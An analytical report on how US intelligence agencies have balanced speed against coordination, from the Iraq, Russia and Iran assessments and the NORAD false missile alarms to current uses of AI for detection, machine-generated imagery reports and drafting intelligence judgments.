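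The two inquiries agree on more than their tone suggests. The committee also acknowledged that the short schedule was one reason analysts did not carry out a formal analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which they list several explanations and test each piece of evidence against all of them. The CIA's reviewers found that much of the work was robust, drawing on 173 intelligence reports and 74 open sources, and that the overall assessment was defensible. They had been instructed to concentrate on its most disputed judgment. They wrote for one agency alone and marked their review as uncoordinated, so the NSA and the FBI had not formally agreed to its account of events.

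Both inquiries therefore support the finding that hurried analysts skipped the alternatives, but neither found that the disputed judgment was false. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018), a summary of its early findings, noted that information obtained after publication further supported the judgment. The committee mostly criticized thin or outdated sections, such as a perfunctory history of earlier Russian interference and an annex on Russian state television that dated from 2012. The agencies' open-source unit updated the annex only after the assessment was published.

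The agencies may not have needed to move so fast. They finished the most classified version three weeks before the president's deadline, although they still had to prepare less classified versions and brief Congress. The CIA's reviewers pointed out that the election was over and saw no operational need for urgency. Officials largely chose the short timeline themselves, and giving the other agencies a few more days might have done little harm.

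### Damage to Iran's nuclear sites, 2025

US aircraft and missiles struck the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June 2025. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued its first damage assessment the next day, as Fortune (2025) reported. The agency judged that the strikes had done serious damage but had set Iran's programme back by only a few months.

The agency gave the judgment low confidence and told reporters that more intelligence would refine it. It also acknowledged that it had been unable to examine the sites, according to Defense One (2025). The report relied mainly on satellite images (Deseret News, 2025). *Early US intel assessment finds Trump-ordered strikes set back Iran's nuclear program* (Flaherty, Martinez and Pereira, 2025) cites an official who had read the report. According to its disclaimer, the agency had not coordinated the report with the rest of the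 intelligence community, and a full assessment would need "days to weeks" of data.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had therefore skipped coordination openly, as agencies have long done with urgent reports. However, the assessment leaked within about a day, before the other agencies had added their views, and the replies the public heard came from senior officials. Ratcliffe said that credible intelligence showed severe damage, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, said the sites would take years to rebuild. Just Security's article *What Counts as a Win?* criticised such statements for not disclosing their sources or how confident the analysts were. The public corrections lacked the confidence level and the warning that the first assessment had carried.

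Later estimates were mostly higher than the first, but they did not settle on a single figure. In July the Pentagon put the setback at one to two years, according to Al Jazeera's *New reports cast doubt on impact of US strikes*. Officials told reporters that newer intelligence had overtaken the first report, The Jerusalem Post reported. A Reuters investigation from May 2026, published by Ynet as *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, pointed to a smaller setback. Its sources said the agencies estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards raised that to between nine months and a year.

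Both ends of that range moved by about six months, which is closer to the Defense Intelligence Agency's "few months" than to Gabbard's "years". The comparison is rough because the time Iran would need to make one bomb differs from the time it would need to rebuild its plants. Iran might be able to build a weapon from uranium it had already enriched even if most of its equipment were gone.

Nobody can yet say whether the first assessment was too low, because nobody independent has seen the damage. A year after the strikes, Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* that inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites and that Iran had not told the IAEA what had happened to the enriched uranium stored there.

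Coordination might have improved the report a little. CIA officials soon cited new information from a source they considered reliable, and intercepted Iranian conversations suggested that the damage was less severe than Tehran had expected. Analysts who compared the two would have known more, but they still could not have seen the underground halls.

Estimates of bomb damage were also disputed or too high in earlier wars. Before the ground offensive in the 1991 Gulf War, the US military command estimated that air strikes had destroyed nearly half of the armour in Iraq's elite divisions. CIA analysts who studied satellite images saw much less damage, and the dispute ended only when ground troops met the surviving tanks. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, but a team on the ground later confirmed 26.

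### Haste and its companions

The agencies were short of time in all three cases, but other things were also going wrong.

| | Iraq, 2002 | Russia, 2016 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first finished paper | 19 days | 24 days | About one day |
| Coordination | A two-day meeting | Under two days, with one meeting | None |
| Access to evidence | Analysts knew too little about key sources | Few people could read the central report; two agencies took no part | Nobody could inspect the sites |
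| Senior officials | The commission found no pressure on judgments | Agency heads set up the process and signed off early | Agency heads replied in public after the leak |
| Evidence | Thin and partly false | Broad, but mainly one report behind the disputed judgment | Mainly satellite images |

Restricted access is the easiest problem to confuse with haste, because it gives some people less time than others. The CIA had collected the central report on Putin's aims in July 2016, and Brennan had kept it in a compartment, a body of secret reporting that only named people may read. The CIA's drafters were part of a small team with access to the report and had months to think about it. Most of the people checking their work got access at the coordination meeting. The State Department's intelligence office and the Defense Intelligence Agency had no part in the paper, so a longer schedule would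 not have helped them. The Senate committee accepted that the sensitivity of the sources justified limiting the drafting to three agencies. The CIA's reviewers doubted that the limits were necessary, since more than 200 officials later received the most secret version.

Faster drafting would have solved only part of this problem. If an AI system had written the 2016 draft in a few minutes, the reviewers could have had most of the week that the authors spent on it, but they would still have needed clearance to read the most important report.

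Pressure from above is a separate problem from lack of time, because another month would not have changed what reviewers knew about their director's opinion. One working day before the coordination meeting, Brennan told the CIA's staff that he, the FBI director and the Director of National Intelligence strongly agreed about what Russia had intended. The drafters consistently said they did not feel pushed towards a conclusion, and the Senate's witnesses said the same. However, a CIA manager recalled that some colleagues who would normally have reviewed the paper chose to stay out of it because of the political atmosphere and the prominence of the agency heads.

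The commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to alter their judgments before the Iraq war, but the coming invasion still affected their work. Analysts knew that US troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, so they leaned towards the worst case without telling their readers. An Energy Department analyst admitted that his department had not wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The coming war created these motives and also set the deadline, so investigators cannot easily separate their effects.

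Thin evidence was the main problem in Iran and a large part of the problem in Iraq. More reviewers can point out that the evidence is weak and lower the stated confidence, as the NSA did in 2016, but they cannot supply a photograph of an underground hall or a trustworthy informant. Delaying a paper to collect more evidence is different from coordination and may be far more useful.

Some losses still look like the result of haste alone. Participants blamed lack of time for the unread final draft and the missing footnote in 2002, and for the unexplored alternatives in 2016. In 2002 careless wording got through a meeting that had too much to cover, whereas in 2016 the reviewers checked the wording closely and neglected the argument. The kind of loss may depend on which step the organisers protect. A line-by-line meeting catches bad sentences, but it does not prompt anyone to propose a different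 explanation unless someone has that job.

These examples cannot show how often hurried coordination goes wrong. Investigators examined the first two papers because they were controversial, and the third became famous because it leaked. The sample leaves out quick papers that caused no trouble and slow ones that failed. The evidence also depends on what people later said they would have done with more time, and the published Senate volume blacks out much of what the officers said about this.

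A better test would take a random sample of estimates, record how long the other agencies had to read each one, and score the forecasts as Mandel and Barnes did in Canada. Even then, estimates reviewed quickly might score worse because urgent questions are harder. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly giving some reviewers less time, although the experimental tasks are usually simpler than deciding whether a foreign government has secret weapons.

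## How have agencies issued judgments with only hours or minutes to spare?

The agencies produced the Iraq and Russia papers by hurrying through a procedure that normally takes weeks or months. They also have procedures designed for speed, the oldest of which predates the NIE. Every fast procedure leaves out some checks, so it matters who may issue the result, what that person must check first, and what the agencies must do afterwards.

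### Publish first, coordinate later

In July 1948 the CIA's director issued a directive with rules for two degrees of urgency, and Kent quotes both sets. For an urgent paper, the CIA told the other agencies as early as it could that it had begun work. The agencies' specialists then met to consider the first draft. After the CIA wrote a final version, each agency either concurred or sent a "substantial dissent", and the CIA published these replies with the paper.

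The CIA sent out its most urgent reports before other agencies had reviewed them, marked them as uncoordinated, and reissued them afterwards if necessary. Readers got the judgment at once and knew that it came from only one agency. But the first version can reach people who never see the second, as happened when the Defense Intelligence Agency's report on Iranian nuclear sites leaked in 2025.

Directives from the 1950s replaced these rules with a single sentence. In exceptional or unusually urgent circumstances, the agencies could skip the outline, the written contributions, the usual drafting stage and the meetings of their representatives. The list did not include approval by the agency chiefs. General Charles Cabell, the CIA's deputy director from 1953 to 1962, used to say that an estimate needed only somebody to write it and the chiefs to act on it. Under the 1948 rules, by contrast,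 the CIA's most urgent reports went out before anyone else had agreed.

### The Suez estimate

Kent remembered one case in which the agencies cut the work to Cabell's two steps. On 5 November 1956, while British, French and Israeli forces were attacking Egypt, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent a threatening note to the British and French prime ministers. Allen Dulles was out of town, so Cabell called the agency chiefs to a meeting at 9.30 that evening to judge how far the Soviet Union was ready to go.

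Kent's office received the State Department's official translation of the note at about nine. His colleague Abbot Smith wrote the estimate in about thirty minutes, with small suggestions from others, and it went straight from the typewriter to the meeting. The chiefs discussed it until almost midnight and agreed on a text. Dulles then arrived from New York, read the draft and, because it was so late, decided not to issue it until everyone had slept on it.

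Writing took about half an hour and reaching agreement about two and a half hours, so an instant draft would have shortened the evening by roughly a sixth. The chiefs agreed quickly because they had one narrow question and one new document to discuss, and each could commit his agency without consulting anyone else. Dulles evidently thought that a few more hours would do less harm than a mistake made by tired people at midnight. Agencies can make the same choice whenever they still have time before the decision.

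### Shortcuts and time limits

Most urgent papers got more attention than this one. When the deadline was slightly less tight, Kent's office wrote the draft without an outline or contributions from the agencies but still reviewed it with their representatives. With a little more time, it sent out a quick outline, met the representatives to discuss the general argument, and spent an afternoon hearing what their agencies knew. Kent's staff tried hardest to keep the meeting with the representatives.

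Kent was blunt that haste made papers worse, and quoted a saying about customers in a hurry, "if they want it bad enough they'll get it bad enough." He thought haste did the most harm to the way papers recorded disagreement. A chairman needs time to discover that two agencies really differ, to try for a consensus, and then to make the losing side write down exactly what it believes. Without that time, the paper may contain a vague sentence that both sides can accept, and its readers will not know that anyone disagreed.

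In July 1981 the Director of Central Intelligence set time limits for each step of a special estimate. Hutchinson (1987), as vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, circulated these rules to the national intelligence officers in *Revision of 1981 Guidelines*. The most urgent estimates had to be ready within a week and could be up to five pages long. The council had 24 hours for the outline, and the drafters had two days to write. Coordination could take up to two days, by telephone if necessary, and the agency chiefs then had 24 hours to approve the text. Less urgent special estimates could take three weeks and be up to ten pages long, while most full estimates took three to four months.

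The rules saved time mainly by making people available. Each agency chief named one officer who could speak for him, and had to release drafters from their other duties until they finished. The council's chairman could shorten the schedule further as long as every agency had an opportunity to dissent and the director approved the final paper. Cabell's version had not mentioned dissents, although the chiefs could always record them when they met.

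Agencies grew unhappy with the pace, according to comments that Hutchinson collected in June 1987. The Defense Intelligence Agency asked the council to slow down so that experts could review the drafts, and the Navy wanted to abolish fixed timelines. The director of the National Security Agency complained that outlines reached him too late to review. He argued that agencies should raise the main issues at the outline stage, because once a draft existed they could do little but "take petty swipes at details". The CIA's reviewers later described the 2016 Russia assessment in similar terms.

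The council's draft rules that July would have given the agencies five working days just to read the final text of a special estimate, except in the most urgent cases. Under the 1981 rules, the whole paper could take only a week. The draft also moved dissents from the footnotes to the body of the estimate, where a hurried reader was more likely to see them.

### Ten minutes to the president

Some information is too urgent to wait even for a round of telephone calls. In the autumn of 1957 the agencies studied their reporting on a crisis between Turkey and Syria and found that urgent items often took more than 24 hours to reach the White House. Messages took an average of nine and a half hours to get from a reporter in the field to an intelligence officer in Washington. Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System* is an early account of the system introduced in July 1958 to fix this.

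Anyone in the field who obtained information that might need the president's immediate attention put the word CRITIC at the head of the message. This sent it by the fastest available route to all the main intelligence agencies and two Air Force commands at the same time. They had to make this decision themselves, because asking permission would have taken too long. But they could not see what people elsewhere had reported, so officials in Washington evaluated each message before passing it to the White House.

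In August 1958, according to an NSA history, President Eisenhower accepted a target of ten minutes for delivering critical information, which no communications system could then meet. The ten minutes began when somebody recognised that the information was critical, so the target left out the time it took to notice. Tidwell reported that messages took about an hour and a half in the first months and an hour or less by the end of the first year.

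Some of the remaining delay was technical. The equipment sent 60 or 100 words a minute, so one reporter's message of about 3,000 code groups, each roughly a word, would have taken at least half an hour to transmit. Another reporter addressed his message to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so staff had to wake the chairman in the middle of the night, and nobody could deliver the message to the officials who needed it until he released it.

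The agencies still use CRITIC messages. The current directive, ODNI's *Critical Information (CRITIC)*, dates from February 2015 (Federation of American Scientists, 2015). Any official in the intelligence agencies may send one of these messages. Qualifying events include the outbreak of a war that touches vital US interests, the kidnapping of a world leader and a cyberattack that disrupts essential services. Officials should send the message even if they are unsure that an event qualifies or have no confirmation of it.

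This reverses the usual caution about weak evidence. It makes sense because a CRITIC is meant to draw attention, and others decide what it means. A false one takes up some of officials' time, but a missing one could leave them unprepared. The rule works only if readers understand it. Tidwell found that some headquarters staff expected every message to be momentous, although many reported a single sign of Soviet hostility that meant little until someone in Washington compared it with the others.

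### How missile warning works

The shortest deadlines are in missile warning. In 1980 a missile from the Soviet Union took about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take far less. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, collected the warning data. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated two false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee and explained the warning procedure in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

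Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. The system uses both because they produce different kinds of false alarms. Natural events in the atmosphere or on the ground can set off a heat sensor, and space debris can set off a radar, but a single object or event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. Engineers call this principle dual phenomenology because the two sensors measure different physical effects.

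In 1980 the satellites and the main submarine-warning radars sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which controlled the nuclear bombers), the command centre in the Pentagon, and a backup in Maryland. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed everything and sent the other three posts its results and how confident it was that the data showed a real attack. Duty officers there could therefore compare NORAD's conclusion with some of the original data.

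If anything looked like a threat, or was merely ambiguous, the posts joined a telephone conference. There were three grades.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Decide whether the data show a threat to North America | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Judge the threat and take first steps to protect forces | 4 |
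| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Respond to an attack | 0 |

The grades kept thousands of routine events away from senior officers. They also tied each level of certainty to a limited set of actions, so a duty officer could protect aircraft but had no power to launch a nuclear attack.

A second kind of sensor helps because independent false alarms rarely coincide. The posts evaluated about 98 possible threats a year. Suppose that all of these came from satellites, that each took ten minutes to resolve, and that radars independently produced a false track once a month, also lasting ten minutes. A satellite event and a radar event overlap if they start within ten minutes of each other, so the expected number of overlaps per year is 98 × 12 × 20 / 525,600, or about 0.045, which is one in roughly 22 years. The radar figures are invented, and the estimate doesn't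 hold if a single fault can produce both signals, as happened on NORAD's screens in November 1979.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an explanation for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to his superior, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no launches, which could not have been true of a real attack. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

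The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the delay before NORAD's assessment as eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from a different moment. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard, had taken off by the end of the alert. The State Department's cable briefing its allies, published as *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979), mentioned the fighters but not the command aircraft.

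The alarm of 14 March 1980 was caused by a real launch, an exercise in which Soviet submarines fired missiles near the Kuril Islands. The range of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, recorded that he was on the line within a minute of the conference starting. It ended five minutes later, when the officers knew that the missiles had come down on Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. They had time to wait for the additional data that showed this.

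The next alarms came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check the lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May the Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too short a time for anyone to act.

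The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. Pavel Podvig, who studies nuclear forces, reconstructed the alarm from declassified records in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). The records differ on some of the times, but they show roughly this sequence.

| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
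| 2 | Its duty officer sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades to a threat assessment conference |
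| 26 | The Pacific commander's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports "no" |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The officers had good reasons to disbelieve their screens. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers changed in a way that no real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the screens were wrong, but the alarm continued for another half hour after NORAD's first all-clear.

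The senators said the threat assessment conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig found this too generous, since the officers could have ended the incident much earlier and instead chose a step that set off more activity. The Pacific aircraft took off because the conference had started, eleven minutes after NORAD had judged the warning false, and stayed in the air for several hours. The people involved could recognise an error quickly but had no equally quick way to stop the procedure.

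NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings appeared again. The bomber crews started their engines a second time. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the Pentagon called a missile display conference two minutes after the first display and that NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the data. The conference ended within about four minutes of the first display, but the Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert for 17 minutes.

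The NZPA-Reuter newspaper report *Second false 'alert'* said that both June alerts lasted three minutes before other information exposed them as false. That may be a fair measure of how long the officers were in doubt, but the forces spent far longer on alert.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's investigators, lists the false alarm of 6 June 1980 as having led to a threat assessment conference. This seems to be a mistake, because a White House note written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that officers had kept the alarm from reaching that level.

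Brzezinski told Robert Gates, later the defense secretary, that Odom once woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Odom called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the time of the first call better because that day's alarm began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington. The published account is second-hand, so the interval may have been longer than a minute.

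To repair the checks, engineers gave NORAD a display of the messages it was sending to the other posts, which it previously could not see. They also changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. All the command centres now had permanently open telephone circuits on which they could identify a false display. NORAD also got a separate test centre, for $16 million, to keep test data away from the live system. It had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but officials had refused for lack of money.

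False warnings continued after these measures. A few years later, GAO's auditors told Congress that the causes of the earlier alarms had received attention but that false events still occurred, according to the summary of their testimony in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

### What makes a fast judgment safe enough

All these procedures set in advance who may act. A CRITIC reporter, a duty officer and the CIA's director in 1948 could each issue a message without first asking the other agencies. The duty officer could start bomber engines, which is easy to reverse, but only senior civilian and military leaders could send the bombers to attack. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the people who decide whether an attack is happening separate from those who choose the response. They found no one who disagreed, although nobody had studied the question formally.

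Agencies making fast judgments also answer a question set in advance. NORAD had to say whether missiles were approaching North America, and those at the Suez meeting had to say how far the Soviet Union would go. This saves the weeks that agencies can spend arguing over an outline, but it leaves little room for an unexpected answer. Podvig suggested that the officers in June 1980 might have finished sooner if their checklist had let them say they did not trust the screen and did not know what was wrong with it.

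Labels such as the CIA's note about missing coordination, NORAD's confidence report and, now, marks on AI-written text show recipients how much checking has taken place. They help only if people can tell one kind of message from another. The test messages of 1980 did not meet this condition, because a single faulty part could turn a line check into a report of an attack.

Officers stopped the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms by comparing the computer's conclusion with sensors that did not depend on it. Independent evidence is the feature that intelligence estimates most often lack. The chiefs at the Suez meeting had one Soviet note to interpret, and another agency's opinion of it would have been a weaker check than a second source. Podvig worried that an AI system could deprive even missile warning of this independent check. If it turned the sensor data into a polished assessment, a duty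 officer might call NORAD and find that nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

The people on duty can correct a judgment only if they have done nothing irreversible in the meantime. Brown assured Carter that the United States would take no offensive action on false information, but he also feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis with Moscow or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. The officers of 1979 and 1980 had the advantage of working in peacetime, when a massive surprise attack was hard to believe.

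## What do AI systems now produce ahead of review?

In 1980, NORAD's computers displayed a missile count, and officers decided what it meant. AI systems now do more of that work. As of late 2026, US agencies use them to find objects in images and send out messages reporting them. Officials have also briefly described an AI-written report and plans for tools that draft judgments.

Detection, reporting and assessment need different amounts of review. Detection picks something out of the data, such as an aircraft in a satellite photograph or one speaker's voice in an intercepted call. Reporting turns a detection into a message, often by filling in a template with the object, the place and the time. Assessment is a judgment about what the facts mean or what will happen next.

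| Output | What officials and practitioners have described | What a reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software that finds objects in video and satellite images, identifies speakers and translates speech | The image or the recording |
| Reporting | Imagery products sent out with no human involvement | The detection behind the message |
| Assessment | Planned tools that draft key judgments; perhaps one AI-written CIA report | Other evidence, other explanations and, much later, events |

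Official vocabulary can hide these differences. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), from Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), uses "AI-enriched intelligence" for any insight that comes partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. The term would cover both a machine-sorted set of photographs and a machine-written forecast. Ellison, of the University of Lancashire, argues in a primer for intelligence analysts that they can judge AI output without knowing how to build the tools, as long as they understand what the output represents.

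### Finding things in the data

Detection is the most established of these uses. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven because its agencies had more drone video, satellite photographs and intercepts than people could examine. Maven's software was in operational use by early 2018. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) now runs the part that analyses images and video.

The National Security Agency similarly uses software to process intercepted calls. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a website that publishes national security practitioners, the software identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can sort millions of intercepts and read only the relevant ones. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to do tasks that take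 days or weeks "much faster".

The deputy head of the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates U.S. spy satellites, explained why in GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, saying his office is looking for "more needles in bigger haystacks" and does not have enough people to go through the data.

Coordination does little to catch errors at this stage. Reviewers can reject a supposed aircraft that turns out to be a shadow, but they do not see an intercept that the software ranked too low for anyone to read. An agency can find such omissions only by having people examine a sample of the discarded material, which another agency cannot do by reading the finished paper.

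### Imagery reports with no human hands

In June 2025 NGA's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced that the agency was sending out intelligence products that no person had worked on. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands': NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* reported that each one carries a standard border reading "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the eighteen intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely. The products' readers included military commanders, the defense secretary and the president.

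The label also has a matrix that separates exploitation, in which an analyst or a program works out what an image shows, from dissemination, in which the product goes to its readers. Readers can therefore tell an image that a person interpreted and a machine sent from one that a machine both interpreted and sent. This distinction is more useful than a general notice that AI was involved, because a mistake in interpretation makes the content wrong, while a mistake in dissemination may only send a correct product late or to the wrong person.

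Software fills in the label from information about each product, an NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense. This keeps the label from slowing anything down. But the label is only as accurate as the system's record of its own steps, so someone has to check that record from time to time.

Whitworth thought that targeting, warning and the safety of navigation might still need a person to double-check the model's output, though he put this as a caution rather than a rule. The labelled products seem closest to detection and reporting. Nothing in his description suggests that the software was explaining events, such as why a foreign army had moved its tanks.

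The "machine-generated" label also resembles the CIA's 1948 note on uncoordinated reports, but it describes who did the work rather than whether other agencies have agreed. A reader would need both pieces of information to know how much checking an assessment had received.

### The CIA's AI-written report

The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced on 9 April 2026 that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts of his speech differ on how much a person contributed. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported only that AI had generated the report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said it was written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, called it fully autonomous.

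Neither Government Executive nor Semafor gave the report's subject, length or readers. Intelligence officers use the term "intelligence report" for both a single item of raw reporting and finished analysis. A summary of one intercepted document would be much easier to check than a judgement about a government's intentions. The announcement shows that the CIA is willing to issue text written by AI, but it is weak evidence that the agency has handed over the work of assessment to AI.

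Ellis said the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the tradecraft standards and flag trends for analysts to examine. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, which the agency would treat as an "autonomous mission partner". The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including work on data processing and translation.

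He also promised that the coworkers would not do analysts' thinking for them. But drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because the writer has to decide what matters most and how certain it is. Those decisions are where the 2002 Iraq estimate overstated its case. An analyst who receives a fluent first draft may correct its facts but keep its emphasis.

The public statements from the summer of 2026 put more weight on human control, but in general terms. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) told technology companies on 30 June that only people can decide which path to follow. He also said that the CIA would take "smart risks", experiment and correct course as it went. This approach is reasonable for buying software, and he reported nearly 400 purchases in six months, whereas a single purchase had often taken three years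 or more. It is harder to apply to warnings, because readers may act on a warning before the agency corrects it.

The National Security Agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference later that summer that AI was meant to help analysts, not replace them. GovCIO reported that the agency's staff give final approval on whether AI systems comply with laws and regulations. Approving a system does not mean reading each message it produces.

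### The air campaign against Iran

The largest known use of AI in fast-moving intelligence work was in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US air campaign against Iran. A Cipher Brief article reports that AI combined targeting data in real time to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

At this rate, if one person spent half an hour checking each target, the work would take roughly 170 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Using three independent readers for each target, the minimum that the Melbourne researchers advised for grading reports, would take 64 people. A large military command could find that many, but they would also need the right training and access. The half hour is an assumption, and planners had probably studied many of the targets before the war began.

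The article does not break the total down, so it is unclear how many targets AI found, how many it only ranked or described, and how long anyone spent on each. Military commanders also approve strikes through their own chain of command, without the kind of coordination that an estimate goes through. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can supply material very quickly, but it does not show whether agencies can agree on a judgment at that speed.

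Lieutenant General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said at the same conference as Kosiba that combat with Iran had "really stressed our system" and that target analysts had found it challenging to work out how to defeat Iran's unconventional attacks. Ratcliffe said technology had let the CIA find an American airman whose F-15E the Iranians had shot down, but he did not specify how much of the search relied on AI.

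The Pentagon has since moved towards letting AI start an action while a person monitors it, under revised principles described in a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Previously, a person took the first step. Under the revised principles, a reviewer would have to notice a mistake and intervene in time, and could no longer stop an action just by withholding approval.

### Seconds to draft, days to agree

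An analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to agree, for someone to validate the sources, or for a manager to approve the paper, according to the same Cipher Brief article. A separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that software has cut some processing of signals and imagery from hours to minutes and can draft an assessment in seconds, while validation and coordination still take as long as before.

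Both articles come from people who want the system to change, and neither gives measured times for particular papers. But their description fits the older record. Even the 1981 rules for the most urgent estimates allowed up to two days for coordination and another day for approval, and a faster draft shortens neither step.

Faster drafting can lengthen the wait for review. Suppose an office can review 20 papers a day and receives 15. If new tools double the number it receives to 30, the backlog grows by ten papers a day and reaches 70 after a week. Someone then has to decide which papers to read first, or reviewers have to spend less time on each.

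The delay also differs among the three kinds of output. A machine can send a templated imagery report straight to its reader because few people would dispute it. An assessment still has to wait for review, so officials may receive a stream of detections with no assessment of what they mean. The officials, or a chatbot they consult, will then interpret the detections.

### Proposals to change the process

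Intelligence officers usually describe their work as a cycle of tasking, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination, in which each stage uses the results of the one before. Several practitioners now argue that speeding up individual stages is pointless and that agencies should replace the sequence.

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) sets out the most ambitious plan. The article, by a retired CIA officer and two serving strategists, appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. It proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time in a network of teams, each made up of people and AI systems. In the first of three phases, AI would automate repetitive tasks and officers would verify its output. It would then become a collaborator that combines sources and helps develop hypotheses, and finally a partner that monitors world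 events and devises strategy. Each team could make decisions within its mission without referring them upwards, under a shared strategy and human oversight.

Removing that referral would save time, and it resembles the authority that duty officers and CRITIC reporters already have. But the article also proposes that the teams shape an adversary's behaviour, and it describes future AI that finds and exploits opportunities to influence it. This would combine judging what is happening with choosing the response, which Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep separate after the false missile alarms. A team that has planned an operation has an incentive to believe the assessment behind it. The article does not explain how another agency would learn of such a judgment in time to object. It acknowledges that its ideas depend on substantial advances in AI.

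The Cipher Brief article that reports AI drafting assessments in seconds proposes a "flattened" intelligence cycle modeled on counterterrorism. Over the past 25 years, counterterrorism analysts have pulled in reports as they arrived and talked with policymakers throughout, instead of sending them finished papers. In the new cycle, software would do most of the processing while people supervised. Counterterrorism is a good precedent for questions such as where a suspect is now, because a raid or a new intercept soon exposes a mistake. But the question of whether a government will build a nuclear weapon may take years to settle, so analysts would not get the same quick correction.

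Another proposal builds analysis into the decision. In the other article's example, an ambassador with 30 minutes before meeting a foreign counterpart asks an AI system for the latest threat picture, tests an assumption against other scenarios and receives a validated assessment. The CIA already has a platform called OSIRIS that summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions. Validation is the hard part of the example, because no agency could review a new answer in half an hour unless it had already agreed on most of the content.

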